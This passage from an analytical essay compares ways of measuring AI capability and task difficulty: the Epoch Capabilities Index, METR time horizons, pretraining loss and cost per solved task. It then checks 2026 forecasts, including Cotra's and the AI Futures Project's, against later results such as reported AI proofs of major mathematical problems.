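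The index converts only roughly into other measures. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), 24 points more than GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon should have doubled every 3.1 months. METR's update from the same month gives about 3.6 months, so the rule still works fairly well, although both numbers come partly from the same kinds of software tasks.

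It works less well for ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

Tools can change benchmark results as much as a new generation of models does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The benchmark would seem 6.4 units easier in Epoch AI's formula with a slope of 1.

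### Hard for models and hard for people

Scales like the ECI measure what is hard for AI, which may differ from what is hard for people. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) compared the two in *How Hard is Math?*, a paper for a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They gave six language models 1,000 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and Omni-MATH. They checked whether the models' accuracy, the length of their answers and the probabilities they gave to their own words matched human experts' difficulty ratings.

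The best of these measures correlated with the ratings at about 0.35 to 0.40, so each explained at most 16% of the variation. On 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates, the correlations fell below 0.10, while human contestants' scores still correlated with the ratings at 0.80. People did worse as the rated difficulty rose, but the models' accuracy stayed about the same.

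The Putnam problems covered only three levels of difficulty. A narrow range usually lowers correlations, but human scores still followed the ratings. The experts rated the problems with human contestants in mind, so we should expect their ratings to agree somewhat with human scores. The six models were also small or old; they included GPT-4o mini and several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Stronger models might perform more like people, or they might solve nearly every problem and therefore show no pattern in their scores.

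Helzerman and colleagues also trained a small language model, ModernBERT, to predict a problem's rating from its text and a human solution. The problems were split evenly across six difficulty levels. The model was right 42% to 57% of the time on new problems from the collection it was trained on, but only 29% to 37% of the time on problems from the other collection. Some of what it learned therefore seems to have been specific to one collection, even though both used the same rating scale.

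### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, its losses would be 1, 2, 1 and 0 bits, an average of 1 bit per word. Perplexity is 2 to the power of this average, so here it is 2. The average is also a description length, because one can use the model's predictions to compress the text to about that many bits per word.

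OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The figures include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to use this loss measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

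In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Loss has some advantages over benchmark scores. Nobody has to decide what counts as a step or a solved task. A new lemma, solver or harness doesn't affect it, because the base model predicts a fixed text. Loss can also still fall, although nobody knows exactly how far, because some of the text is unpredictable even for a perfect model.

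But loss ranks models rather than tasks. A forecaster who knows that the next model will have a loss of 0.70 still doesn't know which theorems it will prove. Calculating the loss on a written proof wouldn't help much, because a long routine calculation can be easier to predict than one inspired line.

The choice of symbols also affects measured difficulty. Models predict *tokens*, which may be words or parts of words. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of study notes, points out that changing the vocabulary can change perplexity. Suppose a model needs 40 bits for a sentence. Its loss is 1.6 bits per token if the vocabulary splits the sentence into 25 tokens, but 2 bits per token if it splits it into 20. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this problem, but renaming a program's variables can still make the program harder to predict without changing what it does.

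The choice of text matters even more, and OpenAI's figures cover only its own code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Paloma* that test text usually mixes many kinds of writing, so one average can hide large differences between them. Their benchmark reports 546 kinds separately.

A developer could also game the measure, for example by training on more code in the same style as the test set. Limits on loss might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without better pretraining.

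Trends since 2024 suggest that loss doesn't capture everything that makes models capable. According to OpenAI, a model's written reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity. Yet Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The fall in OpenAI's loss sped up only 17 months later. If both changes were sharp, no smooth function can convert one measure into the other, because a smooth function can't shift the date of a break in the trend.

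### Cost per solved task

The cost of solving a task includes the search for a solution, failed attempts and any tools the model uses. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 25% of the time, the average cost per solution is $8, provided the attempts are independent and a program can recognize a correct answer. Repeated attempts by the same model often have the same outcome, so on many tasks the true cost will be higher.

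Unlike proof length, cost can be used to compare the difficulty of a theorem with that of a legal brief or a software bug. But cost changes quickly even when the tasks and scores stay the same. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that this is faster than the fall in cost of any other transformative technology in history. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

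Costs also fall at different rates for different tasks. In Epoch AI's data, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a rate of 13-fold a year. Dividing each task's cost by that of a reference task on the same date therefore removes only the part of the change that the two tasks share.

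Cost also depends on the model and the harness. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task at its highest effort setting, about 40% less than Claude Fable 5.1, which got the same score. The better harness on ARC-AGI-3 reduced the total cost from $26,000 to $19,000 and raised the score to almost 100%.

Scrambling the symbols in a formula would also raise the cost per solution. If each of Llama 3.3's attempts at the pigeonhole formulas cost the same, a correct verdict on a scrambled formula would cost 14 times as much as one on a standard formula. A task that no model has solved has no cost per solution, only a record of what people have spent on failed attempts.

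### How the measures compare

None of these measures passes all five tests. The theoretical ones are least affected by new symbols and tools, but they give only upper bounds or statements about infinite families. Measures based on results give usable numbers for particular tasks, as long as the models, tasks and tools stay comparable. For a forecast about real tasks, the best starting point is probably difficulty estimated with item response theory, using the same tools for every model and checking the estimates against human working time. Pretraining loss can add evidence about the pace of progress, but not about which tasks models will solve next.

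| Measure | Unchanged by renaming? | Same order for all reasoners? | Converts to other measures? | Survives new lemmas and tools? | Room above current models? | Can we calculate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in the Frege class | Yes | Untested on models | Within the class, up to a polynomial | A single lemma, but not a stronger system | Yes | Upper bounds only |
| Shortest proof in a stated list | Yes | Untested on models | Gives a lower limit for each system on the list | No, if the list grows | Yes | Upper bounds only |
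| Length in an optimal system | Yes, up to a polynomial | Untested on models | Gives a lower limit for every system, up to a polynomial | Yes, up to a polynomial | Yes | No, and the system may not exist |
| Levin's measure | Nearly | Untested on models | To the time of Levin's search | Falls by at most the tool's length in bits | Yes | Upper bounds only |
| Item response difficulty | No | No | To success rates | No | Only with harder tasks | Yes |
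| Epoch Capabilities Index | No | No | To benchmark scores, and roughly to time horizons | No | Only with harder benchmarks | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | No | Doesn't rank tasks | No known rule | Yes | Yes, down to an unknown limit | Yes, with access to the base model |
| Cost per solved task | No | No | Only at the prices of a given date | No | No value for unsolved tasks | Yes |

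## Checking a forecast of reasoning progress step by step

Every difficulty measure depends on some choice of rules, experts, tools or test problems. Anyone judging a forecast therefore has to find out how much that choice affects the predicted date. These checks help:

1. Name the step and the rules. Find out what counted as one step, which library and tools the solver could use, and how often it had to succeed.
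2. Ask whether anyone looked for a shorter proof. If not, the count is only an upper limit. For a scale in working hours, ask whether a better expert would have been much faster.
3. Look for evidence that models fail more often on the problems ranked as harder, among problems of similar size and format.
4. Restate the trend on a second scale and see how far the date moves.
5. List the tools, lemmas and kinds of training that could change the rules before the forecast date.
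6. Where possible, replace the scale with named tasks and dates.

If nobody can say what counted as a step, the other checks can't be applied. A forecast that fails a later check may still support a narrower claim. For example, a step count that ranks problems correctly but gives different dates on different scales can support the claim that next year's models will solve larger problems, but not a date for a particular problem.

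### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up.

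The forecast clearly states its unit, an hour of work on METR's software tasks by the kind of expert METR hires. But those tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not have confirmed even the median forecast.

The ranking of tasks also remains fairly reliable in this range, which lies far above the flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found. Their data cover Cotra's median but not the upper part of the forecast.

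Cotra revised the forecast in March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

The 12-hour starting point was itself uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that excluding public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate by 40%, to roughly seven hours. The estimate drops because the model scored high on one set of public tasks, and those scores seemed legitimate. The same note suggests that correcting errors in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

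Cotra also questioned whether solo working time is the right scale for long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but they can often split up a month-long project. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham therefore proposed measuring how long a task takes a large team. Solo time resembles proof length, and team time resembles proof depth.

Suppose a project has 32 separate parts of 40 hours each, plus 40 hours of planning and 40 hours of assembly. One person needs 1,360 hours, and a team of 32 needs 120. An AI system that can do 40-hour tasks, check the results and retry its failures might manage the whole project by running many copies of itself. Its horizon would then grow by five doublings if measured by the time one person needs (from 40 hours to 1,360), but by only 1.6 doublings if measured by the time a team needs (from 40 hours to 120). Cotra doubts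 that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

Faisal reports that METR's November update put the best models' time horizon at about a work week. That is above the median of Cotra's January forecast and close to its 80th percentile, but well short of 100 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach 100 hours around April 2027.

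The pace since January depends on where the calculation starts. The increase from Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes, published in December 2025, to 40 hours is three doublings in 11 months, or one every 3.6 months. The increase from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, published in February, is 1.7 doublings in nine months, or one every 5.2 months. We can't tell from these figures whether progress slowed after February, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide and there were new tasks in November.

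A different kind of task would give a very different number. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives another forecast for the end of 2026, for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The expected 50% horizon is years to decades. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so even the low end of that range is 50 times METR's November figure. The expected 90% horizon is more like hours or days. Without the kind of task and the success rate, a quoted "time horizon" could be almost any number between a few hours and a decade.

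Cotra had also forecast named tasks, in five pairs. Each pair had an easier task, with about an 80% chance of AI managing it by the end of the year, and a harder one, with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog, scores them as of 13 August:

| Task | Chance given in January | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
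| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done; several systems got perfect scores |
| Organize a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Unclear |
| Organize a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Not close |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so the list of milestones may overstate progress on other tasks.

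Named tasks avoid the problem of scale but can still be ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers. The January wording didn't distinguish finding a result from explaining it.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In December 2025 it published a new forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One of the model's milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast date for this milestone originally came from extrapolating METR's time horizons.

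The forecast date for the automated coder depended heavily on how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2050.

As a simplified example, suppose the horizon is four hours, the next doubling takes six months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,048 hours, or about one working year. Reaching that horizon would take nine doublings.

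| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First three doublings | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as long | 20 months | 81 months |
| The same | 18 months | 54 months |
| 0.9 times as long | 16 months | 37 months |
| 0.8 times as long | 15 months | 26 months |

After three doublings, the four cases are only five months apart, a gap that is hard to detect with noisy data. After nine, they are more than four years apart. With a factor of 0.8, infinitely many doublings would take only 30 months, because 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30. The AI Futures model applies the factor to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the effect is the same if effective compute grows at a constant rate.

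This parameter describes the difficulty scale as much as AI. If tasks that take people several months mostly break down into tasks that take a few weeks, each further doubling of human time adds less difficulty, and the parameter is below 1. METR's data don't include tasks that long, so evidence about present models can't settle its value.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the same sensitivity and offers a model with eight parameters instead of 33. Fewer parameters make a model easier to check, though its forecast can still be wrong.

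The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed repeatedly during 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, AI Futures Project, 2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they weighted most heavily, uses *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI.

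The forecasters assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. Kokotajlo's median estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

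| Change | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 |

The uplift needed for the milestone matters much less than the horizon parameter did, which is an improvement. The current uplift now matters most. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study's results. METR thought these results were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part.

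Restating the trend on a second scale also shows how much the forecast depends on which quantity is assumed to grow exponentially. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If uplift minus 1 kept growing exponentially at its surveyed pace, uplift would reach 20 in about five more months. If uplift itself grew exponentially at its surveyed pace, reaching 20 would take about ten months.

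In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR had just estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI contributing a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model.

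They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress much. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but that is a different milestone, so the dates can't be compared directly.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the AI Futures model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and the latest from extending employees' own estimates of uplift. Agreement within about a year and a half is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not independent, because several rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic.

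"Twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the published part of METR's evidence uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR had other evidence, but most of what it found most informative is redacted, so outsiders can't check whether it supports the same figure.

Cotra's post also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce the faster progress. Doubling the overall pace of progress might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter about equally, the required labor speedup is the square of the algorithmic speedup, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find raises this to perhaps ten times as fast.

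If uplift rose from 2 in August to 10 in November, then uplift minus 1 doubled 3.2 times in less than three months. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, that would take 16 months. The August figure covers coding and the November figure covers research labor at one company, but that difference hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The August estimate was probably too low, or Cotra's conversion gives too high a number.

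Dated predictions provide a separate check, but summarizing them as a single speed makes the result depend on the method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

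### The mathematics of 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science:

- On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).
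- On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.
- The same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts calls this and the linear programming question the two big open problems in optimization.
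- In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

None of the four is among Cotra's named tasks or the AI Futures milestones. Predicting their dates from a trend in step counts would have required guessing their length, because nobody knows how long a formal proof will be until someone has written one.

Suppose a forecaster had started from Seed-Prover's 4,357-line Lean proof of a 2025 Olympiad problem and assumed that manageable proof length doubled every 3.6 months. A proof of the Yang–Mills result would have been due in November 2025 if it took 10,000 lines, and in November 2027 if it took a million. The actual date falls between the two, but a two-year range is a weak test of the forecast.

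Knowing the proof lengths now would not fix such a forecast. The Yang–Mills proof builds on earlier human work, which the committee said OpenAI had not properly credited, so its length depends on how much of that work counts as already proved. For linear programming, a proof that an algorithm works can be much shorter than the search for the algorithm. Disproving the Hirsch conjecture required finding polyhedra whose shortest paths grow faster than any polynomial. The length of the proof doesn't measure how long that search took.

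Human working time is no better a measure of difficulty for unsolved problems, but it helps show how selection affects the evidence. In March, Cotra suggested that a hard conjecture that a mathematician works on for a year might be a genuine year-long task. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier example of METR's curve (*β* = 0.75) has a predicted 1.4% chance of solving a 2,000-hour problem, so a developer that tried 300 such problems would expect about four solutions. If each problem would take a person ten years, the chance falls to 0.1%, and the expected number of solutions is less than one.

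A few spectacular successes can therefore be consistent with a much shorter 50% horizon, depending on how many problems the developers tried and how hard the problems were. To use the successes as evidence of a trend, a forecaster would also need data on the failed attempts. The successes do show that AI can now solve such problems, which no step count or horizon from early 2026 established.

Forecasters can still predict when open problems will be solved. In late November these included P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. A forecast such as "a 30% chance of an AI proof of the Hodge conjecture by the end of 2027" can be judged without a difficulty scale, although the forecaster needs some reason for the 30%.

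### Signs that a forecast is going wrong

If scores jump suddenly when models may use tools, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, this suggests that the original count depended more on the rules than on the models' ability. Forecasters can correct for this by giving older models the same tools. If the older models gain just as much, the level of the trend was wrong but its pace may be right. If only new models can use the tools well, part of the jump is progress.

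Another warning sign is a trend that bends on only one scale. The forecaster should then plot the same models on several scales and compare when each trend bends. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026, which gives some support to the reported acceleration at Anthropic. But that evidence comes from a different company's models, so it can't confirm that progress at Anthropic doubled.

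Difficulty rankings can also reverse between kinds of task. AI systems got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July, but a month later Cotra still considered planning a wedding far beyond their abilities. Many people can plan a wedding and very few can win an Olympiad medal, so a scale based on human ability would have put these tasks in the wrong order for AI. A forecaster who sees such a reversal should make a separate forecast for each kind of task, since one trend line can't predict when AI will manage both.
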